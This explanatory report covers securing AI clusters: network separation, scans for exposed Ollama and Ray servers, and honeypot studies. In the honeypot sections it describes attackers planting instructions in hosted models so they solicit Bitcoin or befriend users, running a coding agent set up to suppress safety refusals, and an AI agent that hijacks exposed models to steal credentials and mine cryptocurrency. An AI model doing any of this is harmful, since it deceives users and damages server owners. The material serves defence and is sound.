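# Separating and monitoring the networks of AI infrastructure

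## AI servers and the networks that connect them

AI infrastructure is the servers, storage, networks and supporting software that organisations use to train and run AI models. Like ordinary servers, AI servers have processors, memory, disks and network cards. Those that do the heavy computation also have accelerators, which are chips that perform many of a model's calculations at once. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Large models need more memory and computing power than one server can supply, so operators connect dozens or thousands of servers into a cluster. A typical cluster has several networks, each for a different kind of traffic.

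The networks matter for security because an intruder who takes over one machine can directly attack only the machines reachable from it. Lateral movement is the intruder's progress from the first machine to others. The attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to get into a system or take something out.

### A training job

Training a model means running examples through it and correcting its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster that trained a model with 102 billion weights in late 2025. The cluster had 63 servers with eight NVIDIA GPUs each, or 504 GPUs in all. Lablup, which supplies the cluster's management software, measured the traffic in enough detail to follow a job through the machines.

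A job there begins at the scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers. This job needed 60 servers (the other three were spares), and the scheduler makes it wait until all 60 are available, because a job with only some of its servers would hang while setting up communications. Each server then starts a container, which packages the training program with the libraries it depends on. The containers read the training data from shared storage. If the job is resuming, they also read the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state. Each server read about 200 GB over some 25 minutes, and reads across the cluster surged to about 230 GB a second. After that, the storage network carried almost no traffic because the servers worked from their own memory.

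Within a server, the eight GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Servers communicate with each other over InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing. The developers spread each copy of the model over ten servers and trained six copies in parallel. The ten servers holding a copy fetch pieces of the weights from one another as needed. At every step, all the servers combine their gradients, the corrections each has computed, so every server has to wait for the slowest one.

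During the main phase, the GPUs paused roughly every 2 hours and 13 minutes, and each of the 60 servers wrote about 20 GB to storage as its share of a 1.2 TB checkpoint. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints over 55 days, and stored data grew by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints. The storage system must therefore have held several hundred successive versions of the model, which probably makes it a better target for a thief than the GPUs.

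Some training jobs also extend well beyond one cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. The second stage used about 10,500 GPUs for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. In that stage, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs ran the model for each one that trained it. The sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model's code can run, were spread over more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. An operator who assumes that training stays within one cluster would miss the connections between them.

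### A user request

User requests take a different route. They arrive from the internet at the AI gateway, the server that checks requests for models and passes them on. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the gateway chooses a server for each request and balances the load. It also counts tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), limits how much each user can ask, and filters out forbidden or sensitive content.

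The gateway then passes the request to an inference server, which holds the model's weights in its accelerators' memory and generates the answer one token at a time. Before answering, the system may look something up in company documents or a live database, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Those sources are often in other parts of the business or in someone else's cloud. Many gateways also hold keys to several outside model providers, so some requests leave the site again. The answer returns through the gateway. Operators often log both the question and the answer for security and audit, so the logs become a store of private conversations.

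The user never needs a connection to the training servers, the storage system or the machines that manage the cluster. Large datasets and models enter and leave through a separate server, the data transfer node, which moves files between outside storage and the cluster's own storage.

### The separate networks

| Network | What it joins | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| User-facing | The internet and the gateway | Requests and answers |
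| Accelerator, within a server or rack | GPUs, over NVLink | Partial results of one calculation |
| Accelerator, between racks | Servers, over InfiniBand or Ethernet | Pieces of the weights, gradients |
| Storage | Servers and shared storage | Datasets, checkpoints, finished weights |
| In-band management | Scheduler, administrators' tools, all servers | Job starts, logins, software downloads |
| Out-of-band management | Controllers in servers, switches and power units | Power commands, firmware updates, sensor readings |

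The accelerator network is by far the fastest. In the racks that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, NVLink joins 72 GPUs and gives each 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. Between racks, each GPU has 400 Gbit/s in each direction, about an eighteenth as much. To use even that speed, servers rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the operating system, and so without its checks. InfiniBand has RDMA built in, and the Ethernet version is called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). Lablup's cluster used InfiniBand between servers, and Beam's used RoCE.

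Storage networks often use RoCE too. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) explain in *High-Performance Computing Security*, NIST's earlier guide to supercomputers, that the storage system usually relies on each connected machine's operating system to enforce file permissions. A rogue machine that mounts the file system (attaches it as if it were a local disk) therefore controls all the data on it, because its operating system can ignore those permissions.

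The out-of-band network is the least visible of the six and perhaps the most dangerous. It connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the main operating system. An administrator can use the BMC to restart the server, change how it boots and replace its firmware. An intruder could do the same, and Guo and Tomlinson list known flaws that let an attacker move from the BMC into the server. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the company's 2026 design for clusters of its Rubin GPUs, puts the BMCs on a separate network with the management ports of switches, storage and power units. It notes that ordinary users never need direct access to them.

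Clusters differ in how much they separate these networks. Lablup's cluster had physically separate networks for accelerator, storage and management traffic. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with only two networks, one for traffic between accelerators and one for datasets, checkpoints and management. NVIDIA's design for its GB200 racks (2025) runs storage and in-band management over the same Ethernet switches and separates them with virtual networks. The switches tag each packet with a network number and deliver it only within that network. The out-of-band network has its own switches in the racks but joins the upper layer of the shared Ethernet as another virtual network. A configuration mistake in the upper-layer switches could connect networks that the cabling diagram shows as separate.

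The builders of the Lablup and AMD clusters both say they separated the networks to stop one kind of traffic from slowing another. Security was not the main reason, and the separation leaves a large gap for defenders because a training server has a port on nearly every network. An attacker who controls one such server can send traffic to other servers over the accelerator network, to the storage system and to the scheduler. Management servers also connect the networks. In NVIDIA's GB200 design, the cluster manager has a path from the in-band network to the out-of-band devices, which it needs to do its job.

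### What an intruder may want

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* counts the theft of model weights and training data, the sabotage or poisoning of training runs, and attacks on hardware and firmware among the events with the gravest economic and national security consequences. A fuller list of what a cluster holds, with the place where an intruder would look for each item, runs as follows:

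- Model weights, in storage, in checkpoints and in the memory of every inference server. A thief with a copy can run the model without paying for its training and without the owner's filters.
- Training data, mostly in storage. It may be costly, confidential or personal, and an intruder who can write to it as well as read it can corrupt the next model.
- User conversations, in the gateway's logs and for a short time in the inference servers.
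- Provider keys, on the gateway. With them an intruder can send requests to outside model providers at the owner's expense.
- Computing time, on any server with accelerators. Stealing it requires no secret data at all, only permission to start a job.
- A way into other systems: the company databases that the model consults, code repositories, staff workstations.

Exfiltration means taking data out of a site without permission, which requires an outbound path. An attacker can sabotage a training run with only inbound access, so a site that closely monitors outbound traffic can still end up with a poisoned model.

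### An invented site for the worked examples

The worked examples use an invented site with 60 hosts, or machines on the network: 4 gateway servers, 8 inference servers, 24 training servers, 8 storage servers, 4 management servers and 12 staff workstations. Its model weights take up 400 GB, and its internet link carries 10 Gbit/s. The site answers 2 million requests a day, and each answer is about 500 tokens, or 2 kB of text.

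A day's answers total about 4 GB, a hundredth of the size of the weights. At full speed, the link could carry the weights out in 320 seconds. If the inference servers resemble those in Lablup's cluster, which have eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, the whole model fits in one server with plenty of room left. All 8 inference servers may then hold a complete copy, in addition to the copies in storage.

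### Dividing the networks and watching them

Inbound traffic, or ingress, enters a site from outside, such as a customer's question on its way to a gateway server. Outbound traffic, or egress, leaves the site, such as the answer to that question or a management server's request for a software update. Internal traffic, also called east-west traffic, moves between machines inside the site, such as when a training server reads a dataset from storage.

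Segmentation, or segregation, divides a network into parts and allows only chosen connections between them. Without it, an intruder on one workstation at the invented site could try to connect to all 59 other hosts. Segmentation might limit the workstations to connecting only to the management servers. Each part is usually a zone, a group of machines with the same function and connection rules. Guo and Tomlinson divide a whole AI data centre into four zones.

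The rule at the edge of a zone is best written as an allowlist, which permits the listed connections and refuses all others. An allowlist for the 8 storage servers could name the training, inference and management servers. It would then refuse a workstation that tried to mount the file system, even if nobody had foreseen the attempt.

Microsegmentation divides the network further, down to individual servers, containers or jobs. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a data centre with all its servers in one segment, where any compromised device in the organisation may be able to reach every server. With microsegmentation, each server can connect only to the servers it needs for its work. If the invented site ran two training jobs on 12 servers each, microsegmentation would stop the servers of one job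 from connecting to those of the other, although all 24 belong to the same zone.

Zero trust means checking identity and permission on every request, wherever in the network it comes from. CISA describes this as a shift from allowing by default to denying by default, on the assumption that intruders are already inside. An engineer at the invented site who asks a management server to start a job would have to prove who she is and that she may start jobs, even from a workstation in the same building. The check can also depend on circumstances. In CISA's example, a user may do less after hours from an unknown device abroad than during the working day from a known one.

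These measures limit who can connect, but monitoring is needed to show what the permitted connections carry. The gateway has to accept questions from customers. A customer can send vast numbers of them to train a cheaper copy of the model on the answers, an attack known as distillation, without breaking any connection rule. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and responses as a first step against it, because the evidence is in the content and pattern of the questions. Monitoring without segmentation shows what connections carry but does not restrict them. At the invented site, an alarm that goes off when the weights start to leave gives the staff about five minutes to respond.

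A firewall between two zones can both block connections and record the ones it allows, but it cannot monitor traffic that stays inside a zone. Even good records can mislead when read one machine at a time. At one point, a job on Lablup's cluster took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes, although each server's storage traffic looked normal. The engineers found the cause, many small reads from 60 servers at once, only after they put measurements from the applications, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline. This was a fault, not an attack, but a theft spread thinly across many machines could look just as normal on each one.

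Segmentation makes this kind of monitoring easier because a refused connection is itself evidence. A storage server at the hypothetical site has no reason to contact an address on the internet. On an undivided network, an attempt to do so would be one connection among millions, but an allowlist would block it and leave a log entry that someone could investigate the same day.

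## Finding which AI servers outsiders can reach, and what outsiders do to them

At the invented site, outsiders should be able to connect only to the 4 gateway servers. Anyone securing such a site first has to check whether this is true, because nobody will have written a firewall rule for an unlisted server. Official records are a poor guide, since an engineer may have put a model on a spare machine for a week's test, opened it to a colleague at home and forgotten about it.

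### Taking the inventory

The inventory begins with a scan, in which a program tries to connect to every address the organisation owns, on every port. A port is a number that tells a machine which of its services a connection is for. The scan has to run from another network, because a firewall may allow connections from inside the organisation that it blocks from outside. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, suggests using a phone hotspot with no VPN, and warns readers to test only servers they are responsible for. If each of the 60 hosts at the invented site had its own public address, a full scan would need 60 × 65,535, or about 3.9 million, connection attempts, which would take a little over an hour at 1,000 attempts a second.

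Most AI software has a usual port. The table draws on two papers. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated many of these services, and *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet for them.

| Software | Usual port | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 11434 | Runs language models on the owner's machine |
| vLLM | 8000 or 8001 | Runs models for many users at once |
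| LiteLLM | 4000 | Passes requests to several model providers |
| Ray | 8265 | Spreads programs across a cluster |
| Jupyter | 8888 | Runs code that a user types into a web page |
| MLflow | 5000 | Keeps the records and files of training experiments |
| Qdrant | 6333 | Stores documents in a form that models can search |
| Open WebUI | 8080 | Provides a chat page for models |
| Gradio | 7860 | Provides web demonstrations of models |
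| OpenClaw | 18789 | Runs an AI agent as an assistant |

Scanning only these ports would miss servers. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services through FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet, but their breakdown by port puts only 32,355 of them, about a fifth, on port 11434. The exact fraction is doubtful because the sample search in their paper covers only port 11434, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. A full scan takes so little effort that the exact fraction hardly matters.

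An answer on a port doesn't prove that an AI service is behind it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of routers and similar devices, counts a completed connection only as a sign that something is reachable, and requires further checks before calling it an exposed language model. For Ollama, the check is to request the list of installed models. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, anybody can use it. Getting no answer is weaker evidence because, as Cornelißen points out, the same server may still answer on another port, through a domain name, a proxy or a tunnel, or over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

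The software around AI models deserves as much attention as the models. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys, which scans the whole public IPv4 internet, found 113,926 servers running n8n in July 2026. n8n connects AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases, and it stores the credentials for them, so an intruder who takes over one n8n server may get into all of those services. Censys could read the software version on 89% of the servers, and 76% of those, about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Monitoring tools are also exposed. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that left hundreds of GPU servers open to such an attack. Without GPU monitoring, an operator loses the readings most likely to reveal stolen computing time.

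None of this finds machines that staff rent elsewhere. Cloud bills, expense claims and the organisation's own list of domain names are better places to look for those.

A second scan, from an ordinary staff workstation, shows what an intruder who is already inside could reach. It also finds servers that are open only to the local network, which outsiders can sometimes still attack. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes one NVIDIA set-up on Windows that leaves Ollama open without a login. An attacker could reach it through DNS rebinding, in which a victim opens a web page and the attacker then points the page's domain name at the local server, so that the victim's browser sends the page's requests there. The attacker could use those requests to plant lasting instructions in the model without connecting to it directly.

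### Why so many servers are open

Software design, as well as carelessness, leaves AI servers exposed. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that developers often design AI software for a trusted network and leave the operator to isolate it. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine. The documented way to share it is to set the variable OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes it accept connections on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. If one of those addresses can be reached from the internet, so can Ollama, which has no login of its own. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), the maintainers have made clear that they don't plan to add one.

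Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as open to the internet by default. According to Ollama's documentation, as Cornelißen reports it, that is wrong for an ordinary installation. It is closer to the truth for Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers, because Ollama's example Docker command publishes port 11434 on all the host's addresses. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't solve the problem, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw's rules. The remedy is to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, and to require a login for anything that colleagues need to reach from elsewhere.

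Many owners seem to have expected their services to stay private. Hou and colleagues found repeated encryption certificates issued to "localhost", a name that a machine uses only for itself, and they take this as a likely sign of that expectation.

### ShadowRay

Ray is designed to run on a trusted network. Its dashboard deliberately has no login, and according to its documentation, a firewall around the cluster should keep strangers out. Without one, anyone who can connect can submit a job, and the cluster will run it. Attackers exploited this in the ShadowRay campaign, which Hammouchi and Lenzini cite as an example of what happens when operators do not isolate their clusters.

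The security company Oligo discovered and named the campaign in March 2024. By its account, intruders had been taking over Ray clusters since September 2023. They mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs and collected passwords and keys that the jobs had been using. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the missing login was a flaw, arguing that nobody should run Ray on an open network. Some vulnerability scanners leave out disputed flaws, so their users got no warning of this one.

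In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, which spread by itself. The intruders' code used Ray's own scheduling to run on a cluster's other machines, including ones with no internet connection, and then searched for more open clusters. Oligo reported more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet by then, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. In April 2025 Hou and colleagues searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that runs models for users, and found 365 instances.

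### How many servers are open

Gaps of that size are common in this field. The published totals for Ollama alone run from under 8,000 to over 300,000, and several can be right because they measure different things. Some come from direct scans and others from search engines such as FOFA and Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) used Shodan. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports the year-long measurement by Xu and colleagues. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, and *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (ThaiCERT, 2026) repeats an estimate from the security firm Cyera.

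| Count | What it covers | When | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,675 | Open Ollama servers (Rapid7) | 10 November 2026 | Cornelißen |
| 12,269 | Ollama servers with no authentication | February 2026 | LeakIX |
| Over 25,000 | Ollama servers in Shodan's index | April 2026 | insecurestack |
| 36,769 | AI endpoints, 2% of them behind a login (Mysterium VPN) | September 2026 | Paganini |
| 152,137 | Ollama endpoints seen at any time (Xu and colleagues) | Over 362 days | Elzer and colleagues |
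| 267,915 | Servers exposing AI-related software (Censys) | July 2026 | Hinton |
| Over 300,000 | Ollama servers, estimate (Cyera) | May 2026 | ThaiCERT |
| 320,102 | Services from 15 frameworks in FOFA's index | 20 April 2025 | Hou and colleagues |

The gap between Rapid7's figure and that of Xu and colleagues is probably mostly due to how long each measurement lasted. If *N* addresses are open at any moment and each stays open for *L* days on average, someone who watches for *T* days will see about *N*(1 + *T*/*L*) different addresses. With Rapid7's 7,675 for *N* and 362 days for *T*, a total of 152,137 implies that an address stays open for about 19 days. Using the nearly 20,000 servers that Elzer and colleagues cite from Shodan for *N* instead gives about 55 days. These estimates are rough, since the measurements use different methods and a server whose address changes counts twice, but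 they suggest that open servers come and go within weeks. A site that scans itself once a quarter would have about a one in five chance of catching a server that is open for 19 days.

The counts depend as much on definitions. The 320,102 services counted by Hou and colleagues are publicly reachable, but not all can be used without a login. They include 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, which answered fewer than 0.1% of requests without a login, while Ollama answered more than 35%. The number of services also differs from the number of machines. A single domain, nellasushi.es, accounted for 6,206 of the services behind two addresses. Censys counts a different range of software. n8n, which began as a general tool for automating office work, makes up 43% of the Censys total.

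The date of a count matters because both the number of servers and search engines' ability to recognise them change over time. In September 2025 the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers with a Shodan search. insecurestack ran the same search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, and thinks better recognition explains only part of this 22-fold increase.

Censys offers the best evidence of real growth because it compares its own counts, which rose 63% in nine months, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same research that exposure of industrial control systems rose only 4%, so a general improvement in scanning is unlikely to explain the increase. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems and benefits from large numbers, but its report notes that exposure alone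 doesn't show that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

Between 8,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers were probably open on a typical day in 2026. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is hard to reconcile with that range unless it includes servers that have since closed or that never responded to requests from outsiders.

### Traces of strangers

Rapid7 also looked for signs that someone other than the owner had been at work. Anyone who loads or creates a model on an open Ollama server leaves an entry in its model list. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, Rapid7 found entries that pointed to strangers. Cornelißen gives the breakdown, in which one server can appear more than once:

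- 3,091 servers had marker entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address.
- 1,817 had models that came from a bare numerical address.
- 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway registries (a registry is a server from which others download models).
- 1,190 listed gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together. Rapid7 suspects small models under false names.
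- 55 had entries containing coded file paths, for example to the file that holds a Linux machine's passwords.

Some markers from June were still there in November, so their owners had presumably not checked the list for five months.

Such a trace shows that a stranger could give the server commands. If the server fetched a model from the stranger's address, the stranger also learned that the server can open outbound connections. It is unclear how much further anyone got, and Rapid7 has no evidence that the 55 attempts to access files succeeded. The true share of servers with visitors could well be higher than 54.8%, because visitors can delete entries. Any decoys among the 7,675 would also lower the measured share, since some show each visitor a separate list.

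An owner can make the same check by comparing the models listed on the server with those the team installed. Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised if the list has an unexplained entry.

### What decoys record

A honeypot is a decoy server with no real use, which researchers set up to record whoever contacts it. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, every request deserves a look. (Inside a site, a decoy can also serve as an alarm.)

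Elzer and colleagues built a decoy that imitates Ollama with no model behind it. They ran four copies from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed answers, and the other kept track of what a visitor had done and could do simple arithmetic. They added delays as long as a real model would need. Hammouchi and Lenzini imitated 14 services on one server, answered everything from prepared texts and blocked all new outbound connections so that nobody could use the decoy against others. Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, has a network of 14 decoys and uses the data for its product. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) gives the results from that network. Elzer and colleagues also cite HIVE-AI, an academic decoy that ran for 20 days.

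| Study | Decoys | Duration | Requests | Source addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4 | 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 1 (14 services) | 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |
| Lenhard (Vectoral) | 14 | 4 weeks | 426,832 | 11,312 | 1,089 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 (5 services) | 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |

The rates in the last column, found by simple division, agree more closely than the totals do. An open AI server is likely to receive several hundred requests a day from strangers. At the invented site, which answers 2 million requests a day, that would add less than a tenth of a percent, too little to notice in the totals. The requests also start quickly. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and Hammouchi and Lenzini saw the first probes within hours. Strangers can therefore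 reach a forgotten server long before a weekly scan finds it.

Visitors vary widely in how many requests they send, which averages don't show. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, the median visitor sent two or three requests to a decoy, but one address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys. In Hammouchi and Lenzini's data, 71% of addresses sent a single request. A single busy machine can therefore greatly change a count of "attacks" based on raw requests.

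### What the visitors ask for

**Listing models.** Most requests are only for information, with a share of 79% for Elzer and colleagues and about three quarters for Vectoral. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoys across the internet, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against its imitation AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* attributes some 80,000 listing requests to people building target lists. That may be right for its data, but research scanners such as Censys and Shodan request the same information, and Hammouchi and Lenzini found that recognised scanning services made up a substantial share of their visitors.

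**Using the model for free.** Elzer and colleagues logged 56,063 requests to run a model, about 19% of the total. Most were trivial tests, such as multiplying 7 by 8 or reversing a string of letters, which show whether a real model is answering. Only 19 requests sought clearly harmful content. More than a third of the addresses in their study called Ollama's main text-generation function at least once, while Lenhard puts the share at about 6%. The mix of software may explain some of the difference, since Vectoral also imitated LiteLLM and vLLM.

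Some of those who stay use the server as the model behind their own tools. Zenity Labs (2026) caught three operators doing this with its decoys between March and May 2026. Two ran automated programs for breaking into systems, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress safety refusals. The security company Sysdig describes a similar case in June 2026, in which an attacker's hacking tool used an open Ollama server as its model. Open servers are attractive for this because such a tool makes hundreds of requests to a model, and an open server is free to use, with no quota and no account that could identify the user.

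Outsiders who use an open server consume the owner's electricity, slow the service, and sometimes run up charges for the owner. Of the open servers that Rapid7 examined, 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use that model on the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in.

A model that can call tools is more valuable to attackers, since it may be able to run code or query other systems. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* maps the open Ollama hosts that the company found with Censys. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that there were about 175,000 of these hosts and that 48% of them supported tool calls.

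**Fetching addresses.** Ollama downloads models on request, and a visitor can supply a web address in place of a model's name. The server then contacts that address from its own position in the network, an attack known as server-side request forgery. This matters for segmentation because a firewall that blocks a stranger may allow the same connection from the server. Elzer and colleagues recorded a visitor telling the decoy to contact its own login port, a neighbouring internal address and the address where rented cloud machines get their credentials. At the invented site, a stranger could use an open inference server to test connections to the rest of the site.

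Outsiders often begin by having a server call back to an outside address, only to test whether they can make it send requests. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes three weeks of such tests in spring 2026. GreyNoise saw an earlier campaign that peaked over Christmas 2025 with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026).

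**Changing the models.** Elzer and colleagues counted 3,983 attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. Of these, 3,832 were downloads, which came from 45 addresses. Many were probes with invented names, presumably to test whether the server would carry out the request. In 29 attempts, the visitor gave a new model the name of a well-known one, so that the owner's users might talk to it without noticing. In 27 requests, the visitor inserted instructions that would have made the model ask its users for Bitcoin donations. One visitor tried to install a persona called Drakonchik, meant to befriend users and recruit students and researchers for an obscure institute.

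**Mining and stealing credentials.** Some of the attempts to create models carried scripts for mining cryptocurrency. A more elaborate method appeared in November 2026. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis by the AI model Claude working as an agent, describes a Linux backdoor whose recent versions pose as a model registry. When an Ollama server downloads the false model, file names inside it point outside the model folder, which places a mining library elsewhere on the machine. The backdoor finds its controllers through short poems posted online. Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an AI agent, reported by Symantec, that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, doing much of the work by itself.

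Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a program designed to steal credentials. Three addresses sent it 601 times to their imitation of LiteLLM, through a function that would have run it on a real gateway. The program was written to search for about 80 named settings that usually hold keys, then read configuration files and request credentials from the cloud provider. Within three days a second version appeared that also covered Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The stolen data would have come back in the server's reply to the attackers' own request, so an administrator who watches only for new outbound connections would see nothing unusual.

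### What decoys cannot show

Decoys attract people who try every address. An intruder who wants one company's weights has no reason to visit an anonymous server, and a careful one would soon recognize it as a decoy. The simple arithmetic tests could expose it, because a decoy without a model can answer only the questions its builders foresaw. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that skilled visitors will notice and leave. They also prepared false credentials, but nobody used them in eight weeks. They attribute this mainly to the short deployment from a single location and to not yet having planted the credentials where thieves collect them.

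These studies also cannot show lateral movement. Elzer and colleagues recorded none, but their decoys had no other systems behind them for an intruder to reach. We have to learn from real intrusions, such as the second ShadowRay campaign, what intruders do after taking over an inference server and whether they move on to the storage servers or the management network.

The number of real servers compromised is the hardest figure to establish. A decoy can record an attempt to run a miner, but the same attempt might fail on a real server with newer software or no route to the internet. Counts of infected machines are rare. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* gives one, for malware that seems to be related to the backdoor with the poems. Dividing those 3,400 by Rapid7's 7,675 open servers would not give a reliable infection rate,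 because the infections built up over time and the malware may also have entered by routes other than Ollama.

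## Dividing the network into zones and deciding which connections to allow

To limit how far an intruder can get, the operator has to work out which connections the site needs for its work and block the rest. The usual first step is to group the machines into zones.

### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson sort the machines in an AI data centre into four zones, which they adapted from the 2024 guide to supercomputers by Guo and colleagues.

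| Zone | What it holds | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Access | AI gateway, login servers, web portals, data transfer nodes | 4 gateway servers |
| Computing | Servers with accelerators, which prepare data, train models and answer requests | 8 inference and 24 training servers |
| Data storage | Disks, object stores, databases, shared file systems | 8 storage servers |
| Management | Scheduler, name and time services, user accounts, configuration, logs, monitoring | 4 management servers |

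The 12 staff workstations are on the office network, outside these zones, and need their own rules as a fifth group.

Each zone resembles its counterpart in a scientific supercomputer, but Guo and Tomlinson think the access zone of an AI data centre faces greater risks. A supercomputer's access zone mainly serves people with accounts, who log in, move files and submit jobs. In an AI data centre, it must also run the gateway, log requests and answers, and let storage systems exchange datasets with outsiders.

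Requests to a model are also harder to check. A prompt tends to be longer and more general than a call to an ordinary web service, so the usual check on whether a user may access a particular function or record often isn't enough. Guo and Tomlinson base all these arguments on the design of such sites, not on a count of incidents. The decoys described earlier give the arguments some support, since strangers sent them hundreds of requests a day.

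A site's zones may not match the actual routes into it. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway sometimes runs in the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents. Training across several data centres also gives the computing zone its own outside connections, where attackers can intercept traffic. Rules therefore have to be based on each machine's actual connections, regardless of its nominal zone.

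NIST published the first draft of Guo and Tomlinson's text on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It seems not to have released a second version by early December.

### The earlier guidance on restricted zones

Official advice was less specific two years earlier. In April 2024 seven agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations that run models developed by others. It recommends protecting the boundary between the AI system and the rest of the organisation's IT, and setting firewalls to allow only listed connections. It suggests keeping model weights in a protected vault, a hardware security module or a separate enclave called a "highly restricted zone". It also advises operators to inspect imported models in a secure development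 zone before using them, and to have a way of cutting all inbound connections in a major incident.

The advice about weights is hard to follow because inference servers need working copies of them. At the invented site, a restricted zone around the 8 storage servers would still leave up to 8 copies in the inference servers, each one connection away from a gateway. The restricted zone is better at protecting things that inference servers never need, such as training data and unfinished checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access controls.

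### Listing the connections that the work needs

Zones don't restrict traffic until someone writes rules for the connections between them, and writing those rules requires knowing what is on the network. NSA's *Discovery Phase ZIG* (ZIG stands for "zero trust implementation guideline") has organisations collect information on their data, applications, equipment, services and users. The scans described earlier supply part of this information.

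It helps to follow jobs rather than machines. For a training job, an engineer would list the connections needed to submit it, start it, read the data, exchange gradients, save a checkpoint and restart after a failure. Each connection goes into a table with its source, destination and port. The source is the machine that opens the connection. The destination can answer over the same connection without a rule of its own. For the invented site, the table might look like this:

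| Source | Destination | Port | Purpose | Pairs of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gateway servers | 8 inference servers | TCP 8000 | Pass on requests | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| 8 inference servers | 8 storage servers | TCP 443 | Load weights | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 24 training servers | The other training servers | UDP 4791 (RoCE) | Exchange weights and gradients | 24 × 23 = 552 |
| 24 training servers | 8 storage servers | TCP 2049 | Read data, save checkpoints | 24 × 8 = 192 |
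| 4 management servers | The 44 other servers | TCP 22 | Start jobs, maintain servers | 4 × 44 = 176 |
| 12 workstations | 4 gateway servers | TCP 443 | Use the models | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 12 workstations | 1 management server | TCP 22 | Submit jobs, administer the site | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| **Total** | | | | **1,076** |

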